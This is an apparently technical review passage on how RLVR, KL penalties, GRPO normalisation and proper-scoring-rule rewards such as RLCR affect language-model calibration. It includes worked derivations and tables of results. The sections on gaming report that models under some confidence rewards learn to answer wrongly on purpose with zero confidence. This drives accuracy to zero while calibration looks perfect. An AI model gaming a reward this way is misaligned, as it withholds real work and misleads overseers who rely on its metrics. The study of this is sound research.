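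Of these numbers, only the 60% estimates *p*(*y*), the probability that the binary reward acts on. The stated 95% is text the model generates, and the reward doesn't depend on it unless the developer adds a term that scores it. Training can still change the stated number, because the same network weights produce both it and the answer.

Yu and colleagues' score is close to, but not equal to, answer frequency. If a model gives three answers with frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and these match the answers' true chances of being right, the score is 0.41. But the most common answer is right 60% of the time, and a randomly sampled one 46%. Even a model whose answer frequencies match the true chances would therefore not get an ECE of zero on this measure.

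### Why predicting text can give calibrated answers

Developers first use cross-entropy to train a base model, a language model that predicts the next token of existing text. Nakkiran and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report from 2023 as early evidence that the next-token probabilities of base models are usually calibrated. If a question has four options labelled A to D, the next token is the whole answer, so calibrated next-token probabilities give calibrated answers. It is less obvious why answer frequencies should be calibrated when the model writes a phrase or a sentence.

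Nakkiran and colleagues explain calibration by how a miscalibrated model could lower its loss. A model's cross-entropy loss on a text is the sum of its losses on the tokens, which equals minus the log of the whole text's probability. Suppose that on some questions the model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every text with that answer by 6/7, and of every other text by 4/3, would lower the loss by 0.023 nats per question. They prove that a model's answer frequencies are perfectly calibrated exactly when no reweighting of this kind lowers its loss. This extends a theorem by Błasiok and colleagues from predictions with two outcomes to written answers.

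A language model can only make this adjustment one token at a time, starting with the first. Before it writes anything, it must therefore have information about how likely it is to end up at each answer, though not about which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if this information is available throughout the response, a small addition to the network is enough to make the adjustment. They assume, but don't prove, that ordinary training finds such easy improvements.

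To test the explanation, the researchers sampled answers from models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. They grouped answers with the same meaning, then compared how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was correct. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a few words or a sentence, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

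To test whether models can predict their own answers, Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of answers each model would give. On school-level maths problems, models were better calibrated in the response styles where the add-ons predicted well. This supports their explanation, but a correlation across a handful of models and styles can't rule out other explanations.

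Base language models are more reliably calibrated than image classifiers, possibly because their developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of classifiers often keep training as long as accuracy improves. Guo and colleagues observed this in a network whose cross-entropy rose while its test error fell.

### Instruction tuning and chain-of-thought

After this first stage, developers usually train the model to follow instructions. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, typically overconfident. Their theory explains only why training on cross-entropy tends to give calibration, and many instruction-tuned models have also trained on other objectives, so it doesn't predict this result.

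Their most informative comparison uses three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned with cross-entropy on example responses, and that fine-tuned version after direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model to prefer one of two responses and does not use a proper loss. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two. This suggests that the objective, rather than instruction data as such, harmed calibration, but DPO is not the same as training on answers checked for correctness.

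Chain-of-thought, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers, also disrupts calibration. On a hard problem, the model can't predict its final answer until it has done the reasoning, so it lacks the information it needs to calibrate that answer. Base models that reasoned in writing about maths problems were underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up much less than 100% of the samples.

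Sharpening the answer distribution can help an underconfident model. Suppose the most common answer always has a frequency of 0.70 and is right on 98% of problems. Raising its frequency to 0.98, while keeping the other answers in the same proportions, lowers cross-entropy by 0.28 nats and makes a single sampled answer more reliable. Raising it further to 0.9999 increases cross-entropy by 0.09 nats. Training on correctness could therefore improve calibration at first and harm it later, and the harm begins after less sharpening on harder problems. Instruction-tuned models that used chain-of-thought were still underconfident on the school-level problems but overconfident on a harder set of mostly competition-level problems.

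### Calibration before and after RLVR

Three studies from 2026 compare models before and after RLVR. The results for Yu and colleagues are averages over four sets of factual questions.

| Study and model | Test questions | Confidence measured | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Five maths sets | Token probability | 49.0%, 60.4% | 0.311, 0.248 |
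| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Five maths sets | Stated | 46.4%, 57.4% | 0.435, 0.372 |
| Fan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Seven maths sets | Stated | 43.9%, 70.6% | 0.472, 0.199 |
| Fan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Four code sets | Stated | 45.5%, 58.1% | 0.418, 0.182 |
| Yu and colleagues, Llama | Four factual sets | Answer agreement | 41.6%, 44.9% | 0.173, 0.186 |
| Yu and colleagues, Qwen | Four factual sets | Answer agreement | 33.2%, 33.8% | 0.259, 0.258 |
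| Yu and colleagues, Mistral | Four factual sets | Answer agreement | 42.9%, 44.3% | 0.201, 0.206 |

RLVR did not generally raise ECE in these models. ECE fell in every comparison where accuracy rose by more than ten points, and it hardly changed in the others.

Fan and colleagues' maths results show how ECE can fall without the model becoming more cautious. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, average stated confidence was about 0.91 both before and after training, while accuracy rose from 44% to 71%, so the model was still overconfident, but by less. On code, average stated confidence probably fell, from about 0.87 to 0.76 or less.

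Calibration improved less on unfamiliar tasks. A model trained on code had an ECE of 0.335 on maths, and one trained on maths had an ECE of 0.315 on code. Both were better calibrated than the untrained model but clearly worse than the models trained on the task itself.

Yu and colleagues' Llama results show a similar difference between familiar and unfamiliar questions. They trained the model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 18.8% to 30.8%, and ECE fell from 0.295 to 0.257. On the other three question sets, accuracy barely changed but ECE rose, with the largest increase, from 0.119 to 0.169, on a set of real search questions. Training seems to have made the answers more consistent on all four sets but more accurate mainly on the kind of question it used.

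Yu and colleagues attribute the problem to a reward that gives every wrong answer zero, whether the model's wrong answers are all the same or all different. The model can therefore learn to repeat one wrong answer as consistently as it would a right one. They added a reward for correct answers that agree with the other samples and for wrong answers that disagree with them. For Llama, this reduced average ECE from 0.186 with RLVR alone to 0.108, but average accuracy was about two points lower.

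The models were overconfident before RLVR began. Ma and colleagues tested models from several families on problems from the AMC, another American mathematics competition, and every one had an ECE above 0.3. This is compatible with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that base models are calibrated, because the two studies differ in what they tested and how. Ma and colleagues use "base" for the model before RLVR, which may already have been instruction-tuned, and they measured token probability on long solutions instead of how often an answer recurs.

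Their token-based figures also need careful reading. They define confidence as the product of all the token probabilities in a response, but that product would be close to zero for a typical solution, so they probably averaged over tokens. They report that average confidence on AIME problems rose above 0.98 during training. But ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. The trained model's ECE of 0.370 and accuracy of 42.5% on AIME 2024 therefore imply an average confidence of at most 0.80. The reported confidence and ECE must come from different responses or different calculations.

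Their measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on average across the five maths sets, and from 0.431 to 0.505 on AIME 2024 alone. After training, this measure is larger than ECE, which is impossible under the formula they give, so they probably averaged the gap only over predictions in overconfident bins. For stated confidence, the same measure fell from 0.426 to 0.363. Their results support the conclusion that the model stayed overconfident, but whether RLVR made it more overconfident depends on which kind of confidence one measures.

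Stated confidence has its own weaknesses as a measure. Fan and colleagues found that models use only a handful of different values, so right and wrong answers often get the same number. Yu and colleagues found that a model trained to state its confidence gave different numbers in responses with the same answer.

### Problems with one right answer

A maths problem has one right answer, so the ideal predictive distribution gives that answer a probability of 1. Pushing probabilities toward 0 and 1 during training is therefore correct for problems that the model can reliably solve.

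On other problems, the model is uncertain which answer is right. Suppose it has three candidate answers for each of 1,000 new problems. The first is right on 600 problems, the second on 300 and the third on 100, and nothing in the model's reasoning indicates which problems are which. Its best report for each problem is then (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), even though each problem has only one right answer, as with the blurry photograph. To put all its probability on the right answer every time, the model would have to be able to solve all 1,000 problems.

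RLVR can reduce some of this uncertainty by teaching the model to solve more problems. If that were its only effect, the trained model's near-certain answers would nearly always be right. In Fan and colleagues' maths results, however, stated confidence was around 0.9 while accuracy was 71%.

Ma and colleagues suggest one reason confidence gained on training problems might carry over to problems the model can't solve. A network's logits change smoothly as its input changes, but changing one number in a problem can change the right answer completely. A model that is almost certain on a training problem will therefore tend to be almost certain on similar problems, including those where it is wrong. The argument is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

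### The optimum under a KL penalty

Without a penalty, every policy that always answers correctly gets the full reward, however it divides its probability among the correct texts, as Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. Ma and colleagues state that an optimal policy must put all its probability on a single text, but their proof allows any mixture of correct texts.

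A KL penalty keeps the model close to a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. If the reference model gives answer *i* a probability of *p*ᵢ, the answer's expected reward is *r*ᵢ and the penalty has strength β, training maximises

Σ πᵢ*r*ᵢ − β Σ πᵢ ln(πᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

over all distributions π. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which enforces the condition that the probabilities add to one. Setting the derivative with respect to πᵢ to zero gives

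*r*ᵢ − β(ln(πᵢ/*p*ᵢ) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for ln πᵢ gives ln *p*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer. The best distribution is therefore

πᵢ = *p*ᵢ exp(*r*ᵢ/β) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ exp(*r*ⱼ/β)

This solution is unique. Dymetman shows that the objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence of π from this distribution, so every other distribution scores lower. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) identifies the formula with the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and traces its use in control theory to work by Emanuel Todorov and, independently, Hilbert Kappen in the 2000s.

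The model can't tell the 1,000 problems apart, so the formula uses each candidate's average reward, which is its chance of being right (0.6, 0.3 or 0.1). We assume the reference model reports exactly these probabilities.

| β | Best distribution | Expected reward | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.460 | 0.898 |
| 1 | 0.68, 0.25, 0.07 | 0.490 | 0.913 |
| 0.1 | 0.975, 0.024, 0.001 | 0.592 | 1.813 |
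| 0.01 | almost 1, 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, 3 × 10⁻²³ | 0.600 | 14.4 |

The reward adds (*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)/β to the log ratio of the probabilities of any two answers *i* and *j*. A calibrated reference model therefore becomes overconfident at every value of β, though only slightly when β is large. The penalty limits how far the distribution moves from the reference, but the objective does not favour calibrated probabilities. The penalty also preserves any overconfidence the reference model already has.

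These figures are for raw rewards. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 when each reward is 0 or 1. This at least doubles the differences between rewards, which weakens the penalty roughly as much as at least halving β would.

If one answer has the highest expected reward, the best distribution puts nearly all its probability on that answer as β approaches zero. If several texts tie for the highest, it approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with all the wrong texts removed. The correct texts keep their relative probabilities, so a low β doesn't by itself eliminate variety among them.

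A real network may be unable to represent the filtered model, and with a small β, a much narrower distribution can then score higher on the objective. Dymetman gives an example with five texts, three of them correct. The reference model gives the correct texts probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, so the filtered model gives them 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. One policy stays close to these proportions but is wrong 7% of the time, while another is wrong only 2% of the time but gives a single correct text a probability of 0.88. When β is below about 0.064, the narrower policy scores higher because its five-percentage-point advantage in correctness outweighs its larger penalty. Sinha and colleagues similarly warn that developers must tune the penalty carefully to prevent such concentration.

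Many developers now leave the penalty out. Dymetman notes recent arguments that it is too conservative for long chain-of-thought reasoning. Ma and colleagues set it to zero, as did Wang and colleagues, so the calibration changes they measured occurred with no explicit penalty for moving away from the original model.

### Better ranking without better calibration

Some methods aim only to make the model more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Wang and colleagues measure this with AUC, comparing the average log-probability per token of right and wrong responses to the same question. When they trained two Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO, accuracy rose while AUC fell.

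Wang and colleagues explain the decline in AUC by considering pairs of responses to the same question. Averaged over such pairs, the GRPO gradient (without the division by the standard deviation) widens the gap between the scores of a right and a wrong response, with the same strength however wide the gap already is. AUC depends only on whether the right response has the higher score. Suppose two pairs both have a gap of 0.5. Changing the gaps to 2.0 and −0.5 raises their sum from 1.0 to 1.5 but halves the AUC, because the second pair is now in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues prove that the GRPO objective therefore doesn't guarantee a good AUC, but they don't prove that AUC has to fall, so the evidence for the decline is experimental.

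Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO) replaces the constant push with the gradient of the logistic loss, one of the losses that Gao and Zhou proved lead to the best ranking. The push is strongest for pairs of responses in the wrong order and weakens as the gap between correctly ordered responses grows. CAPO also ignores correct responses that the original model found very unlikely, which may be lucky guesses, and wrong responses that it found very likely, which may contain only a small mistake.

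On problems from the 2025 AIME, AUC was 0.78 with CAPO and 0.63 with GRPO for the smaller model, and 0.79 and 0.54 for the larger one. Accuracy was similar or better with CAPO. A developer who wants to choose among several sampled answers needs a better ranking. When Wang and colleagues used the models' confidence to help make this choice on AIME problems, accuracy was five points higher with CAPO than with GRPO for both models.

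Training for AUC doesn't make the scores usable as probabilities, because AUC depends only on their order. Wang and colleagues targeted ranking partly because an average token probability does not estimate the chance that an answer is correct.

AUC averaged over questions misses a further problem because it only compares answers to the same question. Suppose a model gets 80% of its attempts right on an easy question and 20% on a hard one.

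| Question | Share of attempts right | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Hard | 20% | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The AUC within each question is a perfect 1, so the average is 1. If both questions are equally common, average confidence is about 0.96 while accuracy is 50%. Ranking all the answers together gives an AUC of only 0.36, because most wrong answers are to the hard question, where confidence is higher.

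An order-preserving recalibration map can do little to correct these scores, because the model is more confident on the question it usually gets wrong. The developer would also need an estimate of each question's difficulty, such as how often the model's sampled answers to it agree.

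## Rewards built from proper scoring rules

A binary correctness reward does not depend on the confidence a language model states. Developers can instead ask for a confidence with every answer and reward it with a proper scoring rule.

### An answer and a confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. Each training question goes through four steps:

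1. The model reasons in writing and gives an answer.
2. It writes an analysis of where the answer could be wrong, then states a confidence *c* between 0 and 1.
3. A checker sets *y* to 1 if the answer is right and to 0 if it is wrong.
4. The model receives the reward *y* − (*c* − *y*)².

The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus a Brier penalty on the stated confidence. At a confidence of 0.6, the reward is 0.84 for a correct answer and −0.36 for a wrong one.

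If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p*(1 − (1 − *c*)²) − (1 − *p*)*c*² = *p*² − (*c* − *p*)²

For any answer, the best confidence is *c* = *p*, which makes the second term zero. The remaining *p*² is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability as the confidence. If its three candidate answers are right with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it should always give the first one with a confidence of 0.6, for an expected reward of 0.36.

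RLCR calibrates the confidence the model states after its answer, but not how often the model gives each answer. A model that sampled the three answers in proportion to their probabilities, and stated each answer's probability as its confidence, would receive an average reward of only 0.244. Training therefore still pushes the model to repeat its most probable answer, as the binary reward does.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

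Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires two particular paragraphs, and they removed neither, one or both so that the model often couldn't answer reliably. In a separate run, they trained on 15,000 maths problems. They tested each model on the kind of question it had trained on and on several datasets it hadn't trained on. For comparison, they also trained another 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right.

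| Training | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: correctness, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths: none | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Maths: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
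| Maths: correctness, with classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Maths: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy on familiar questions and greatly reduced ECE. But the drop in ECE exaggerates how much the model learned about its own mistakes. After training on correctness alone, the HotpotQA model gave almost every answer a confidence near 100%, which is why its accuracy and ECE add up to 1. Replacing its confidence with a constant 63%, about its accuracy, would have brought ECE close to zero without changing any answers.

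The squared error of the stated confidence is a better test. A constant forecast equal to the RLCR model's accuracy would score 0.235 on HotpotQA and 0.198 on maths, while the model's own confidences scored 0.21 and 0.17. The confidences therefore carry only a modest amount of information about which answers are right.

On unfamiliar questions, a developer doesn't know the accuracy in advance, so they can't choose the right constant. RLCR is more useful there because it roughly halved ECE, while correctness-only training made ECE worse than before training. RLCR's ECE was still above 0.2, which is poor, and this average covers question sets with very different results. On CommonsenseQA, for example, every model was right about 90% of the time and the correctness-only model always stated 85% to 100% confidence, so it looked well calibrated.

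The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When Damani and colleagues prompted the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding an analysis to the correctness-only model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The size of the gain also depended on the starting model. With OLMo-2-7B, RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09, against 0.38 for correctness-only training. With Qwen3-8B, it was 0.23, against 0.36.

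### When a wrong answer pays

The correctness term in RLCR's reward is essential. Under the Brier penalty alone, a model can earn a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only this penalty, its accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 63% to zero, and its ECE also fell to zero.

Adding a reward of 1 for correctness doesn't always solve the problem. With a log score in place of the Brier penalty, a right answer earns 1 + ln *c* and a wrong one ln(1 − *c*). A deliberate miss with zero confidence still earns 0. An honest attempt earns, on average,

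*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

which is negative whenever *p* is below about 0.65. The model then earns more by writing "Unknown" with zero confidence than by trying. The table gives the expected reward of an honest attempt under four rewards. The "hybrid" pays *c* for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one.

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Correctness with doubled Brier penalty | Correctness with log score | Hybrid |
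|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

In every negative entry, the deliberate miss earns a higher expected reward. For the log score, raising the reward for correctness narrows the range of probabilities where this happens but never eliminates it. With a reward of 5 instead of 1, the miss still earns more when the chance of being right is below about 2%.

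Damani and colleagues proved that a fixed reward for correctness can remove the problem if the scoring rule is bounded. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to rewards in which the amount given for correctness can also depend on confidence. In these rewards, a right answer with confidence *c* receives *f*(*c*) and a wrong one receives *g*(*c*). If the reward is proper, an honest model's expected reward is a convex function of *p*, the probability that its answer is right. The tangent to this curve at *p* runs from *g*(*p*) at 0 to *f*(*p*) at 1. Its slope is therefore *f*(*p*) − *g*(*p*), so the curve rises wherever a right answer receives more than a wrong one at the same confidence.

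A convex curve has its smallest slope at its left end, so it is enough to check confidences close to zero. There, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR just meets this condition, because both earn 0. The doubled Brier penalty fails it, because a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one 0. The log score also fails, because the reward for a right answer has no lower limit.

The hybrid reward also passes, although it is unbounded. Its penalty grows without limit only when the model is nearly certain of a wrong answer, and the model can't avoid that penalty by answering incorrectly on purpose. A reward can therefore penalize confident mistakes as severely as cross-entropy does and still encourage the model to try to answer correctly.

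### Averaging over quizzes

Tan and colleagues also derive these rewards from a quiz that Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed. A right answer scores 1, declining to answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −*t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a threshold stated in the quiz. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer scores −9. Answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above *t*.

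Suppose the model states a confidence *c*, which counts as answering every quiz whose threshold is below *c* and declining the others. Adding up its results over all thresholds, with equal weight on each, gives the hybrid reward, which is *c* for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. Weighting each threshold *t* by 2(1 − *t*) instead gives exactly RLCR's reward.

RLCR puts little weight on thresholds near 1, so its reward depends less on how useful the confidences are to users who act only when an answer is almost certainly right. The penalty for a wrong answer at a confidence of 0.999 is about 1 under RLCR and 5.9 under the hybrid.

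A model learns much less about calibration from a reward with a single threshold than from a proper scoring rule. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering earns more on average than declining only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The model matched RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA, but its ECE was 0.31 because it had only learned whether its chance of being right was above or below 50%.

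### Gaming in practice

Damani and colleagues built a small task to test whether a model would learn to answer wrongly on purpose. The model sees up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options, then either predicts the next draw or answers −1 with zero confidence. With RLCR, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. With the log score, it answered −1 almost every time, for an accuracy of zero and a perfect ECE. On HotpotQA, however, accuracy with the log score was 59.5%, close to the 62.1% with RLCR.

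Tan and colleagues found gaming on ordinary datasets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA, on a version of HotpotQA with two sources missing from each question, and on two sets of maths problems, including DeepMath. The table gives some of the accuracies.

| Reward | Missing sources, easy | Missing sources, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 65.7% |
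| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness with log score | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 64.7% |
| Correctness with doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 65.1% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 65.0% |
| Hybrid | 61.1% | 19.2% | 33.1% | 64.4% |

The results on the questions with missing sources fit the theory. A model earns more reward by deliberately missing a question than by trying to answer it when its chance of success is below 65% under the log score, or below 50% under the doubled Brier penalty, and the log score did more harm. Both rewards also hurt accuracy more on hard questions than on easy ones. With the log score, the model kept about a third of its accuracy on easy questions and a tenth on hard ones. A developer who looked only at calibration would not notice this loss, since a model that declines the hard questions with zero confidence is well calibrated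 on them.

The incentive alone doesn't explain the full collapse on DeepMath, because a model that maximised either reward would still attempt the problems it usually solves. The trained model may have stopped trying so early that training no longer produced real attempts to reward.

On DeepMath, accuracy was 20 points lower with the hybrid reward than with the correctness reward alone, even though in theory the hybrid gives the model no reason to answer wrongly on purpose, so a reward with the right optimum can still be hard to learn from.

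Scaling down the log score also limits gaming. Tan and colleagues multiplied it by about 0.19, so that a deliberate miss raises the expected reward only when the chance of being right is below about 1.3%. Accuracy stayed level with that of correctness-only training. Clipping the stated confidence would remove the incentive even then. Damani and colleagues instead applied the Brier penalty only to the words of the analysis and the confidence, so that it could not influence the answer. Starting from the correctness-only model, this gave 62.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.08 on HotpotQA.

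The choice among rewards that can't be gamed affects whether a model tends to be overconfident or underconfident when it can't judge its chances exactly. RLCR penalises both errors equally, while the hybrid penalises overconfidence more. Tan and colleagues also built rewards that penalise underconfidence more. Across most of their models and datasets, stated confidence relative to accuracy followed the predicted order, with correctness-only training producing the most overconfidence.

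Some rewards for confidence aren't proper. Tan and colleagues mention one by Luo and colleagues (2026) that optimises the area under the risk–coverage curve. This curve plots the error rate among accepted answers as a user accepts more of them, starting with the most confident. Like AUC, the area depends only on the order of the confidences, so optimising it gives the model no reason to state calibrated ones.

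### Rewarding a set of answers

RLCR trains a model to output one answer and one confidence, which describe only part of its uncertainty. If the model outputs 12 with a confidence of 0.6, a user can't tell how the other 0.4 divides between 15 and 18. Sampling more answers doesn't reliably show this. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and summed the confidences of the distinct ones, the totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but above 1 on unfamiliar questions. Valid probabilities can't sum to more than 1 when only one answer can be right.

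*Reaching Beyond the Mode* therefore trains models to write several candidate answers in one response. Tan and colleagues note that Shuford, Albert and Massengill analysed a related scheme in 1966. In that scheme, a respondent lists several options with a confidence in each and earns a fixed bonus if the right one is on the list.

The algebra behind RLCR shows why letting a model list several answers can help. Suppose the reward is the sum of *y* − (*c* − *y*)² over all the answers listed. If the model's stated confidence *c* in each answer equals its probability *p*, its expected reward is the sum of *p*². With probabilities of 0.6 for 12, 0.3 for 15 and 0.1 for 18, listing 12 alone gives an expected reward of 0.36, adding 15 raises it to 0.45, and adding 18 raises it to 0.46. The model no longer has to give up the first answer to list the others, so it gains by keeping them and stating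 their probabilities correctly. If the list is long enough, it reports its whole predictive distribution.

However, the checker must count each answer only once, even if the model repeats it in different words. If it rewarded each copy, writing 12 three times would score 1.08, and the reward would again favour dropping the other answers.

### How GRPO distorts a proper reward

A proper scoring rule gives the highest expected reward when the model reports the true probabilities. But training estimates each update from a few samples rather than from that expectation, and if the updates are wrong on average, the model can still move away from the true probabilities.

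Bereket and Leskovec (2025) demonstrated a reward built from the log score in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. Their models state the probability that an event will happen, and the reward is the log of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The models give no separate answer, so they cannot deliberately get one wrong.

Their first test used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes". The model was a simple table that learned how often to state each probability from 0.01 to 0.99 for each category. In the second test, Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a given gene would have a strong effect on a cell, with real laboratory results as the outcomes. They compared GRPO with GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, PPO, and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which compares each reward with the average of the other samples' rewards.

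| Method | ECE, artificial | ECE, genes | Accuracy, artificial | Accuracy, genes | AUC, artificial | AUC, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% | 67% | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% | 68% | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% | 67% | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 75% | 68% | 0.82 | 0.72 |

On the artificial data, standard GRPO pushed its predicted probability for every category to 0.01 if the true rate was below 0.5 and to 0.99 if it was above. That explains the ECE, since a confidence of 0.99 minus an accuracy of 0.75 is 0.24. Accuracy didn't change because no prediction crossed 0.5.

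This happens because all the samples in a group are scored against the same outcome. Suppose an event's true probability is 0.7 and a group contains two reports, 0.6 and 0.8. If the event happens, the reward for 0.8 is 0.29 higher than the reward for 0.6. If it doesn't, the reward for 0.8 is 0.69 lower. Weighted by 0.7 and 0.3, these differences almost cancel, as they should for two reports on either side of the true probability.

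Dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences equal to 2. The report of 0.8 then scores 2 higher in 70% of cases and 2 lower in the other 30%, so it averages 0.8 higher. The division has removed the log score's larger penalty for overconfidence, so whichever report scores better on the more frequent outcome has the higher average. For the same reason, 0.9 would average higher than 0.8, and 0.99 higher than 0.9.

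With many samples, a formula describes the bias. The division gives each outcome a weight of its probability divided by the spread of the rewards under that outcome. If the reports vary a little around *r*, the spread of ln *r* is proportional to 1/*r* and that of ln(1 − *r*) to 1/(1 − *r*). The update therefore behaves as if the odds of the event were

true odds × *r*/(1 − *r*)

The update's target rises as the model becomes more confident. If the reports start at the true value of 0.7, the update moves them toward 0.84. Once they reach 0.84, the target becomes 0.93, and after that 0.97.

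Choosing another proper score doesn't help. Tan and colleagues' conditions imply that, under any smooth proper reward, the reward for a wrong answer changes *c*/(1 − *c*) times as fast with confidence as the reward for a right one. So the ratio of the spreads is the same for the Brier score as for the log score, and so is the formula above. Bereket and Leskovec found a similar bias for the Brier score when they simulated the updates, though they trained models only with the log score.

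Subtracting the group's average reward is harmless by comparison. Because the average includes the sample's own reward, subtracting it multiplies the expected update by (*G* − 1)/*G*, where *G* is the group size, but doesn't change its direction. Bereket and Leskovec also ruled out clipping, which limits how far one batch can move the model, as a cause of the bias. Changing the clipping threshold from 0.2 to 0.001 had no effect on the bias.

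Recalibration could undo only part of the damage. On the artificial data, categories with true rates of 0.55 and 0.95 both get predictions of about 0.99, so no recalibration map can separate them, which is why AUC also fell. The gene experiment probably overstates the damage a careful developer would see. Bereket and Leskovec kept the checkpoint with the best validation reward for the other methods. For GRPO, they kept one from the same late stage, well after its validation reward had begun to fall, to see where training led.

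Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both left out the division by the standard deviation. Their good calibration results are therefore evidence for a proper reward combined with an update that preserves its incentives. A developer who used RLCR's reward in standard GRPO could get different calibration results. The formula would not apply exactly in that case, because the samples in a group may give different answers and so have different outcomes.

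### More than two outcomes

In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to events with several possible outcomes. Their system, AlphaBet, trains a language model to forecast questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model searches a news archive up to a given date, reads articles and reports a probability for each outcome. Its reward is the negative Brier score, and training again leaves out the division.

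They proved that with the division and a large group, the update aims for a different distribution from the true one. If outcome *k* has true probability *q*ₖ, and σₖ is the standard deviation of the rewards that the model's various reports would earn if *k* happened, the target is

*q*ₖ/σₖ, divided by the total over all outcomes

GRPO also adds a tiny constant to each σₖ to avoid dividing by zero. If the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the spreads are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, the ratios of probability to spread are 3, 0.5 and 0.1, which gives a target of about (0.83, 0.14, 0.03). Reporting this target instead of the true probabilities raises the expected cross-entropy from 0.90 to 1.06 nats.

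The target equals the true probabilities only if all the spreads are equal. It is sharper whenever the more probable outcomes have the smaller spreads, which tends to happen when the reports already agree on a favourite. With other spreads, the distortion takes other forms:

| Spreads | Target for true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | None |
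| 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.83, 0.14, 0.03 | Concentration on the top outcome |
| 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.38, 0.31, 0.31 | Flattening |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | Shift toward the third outcome |

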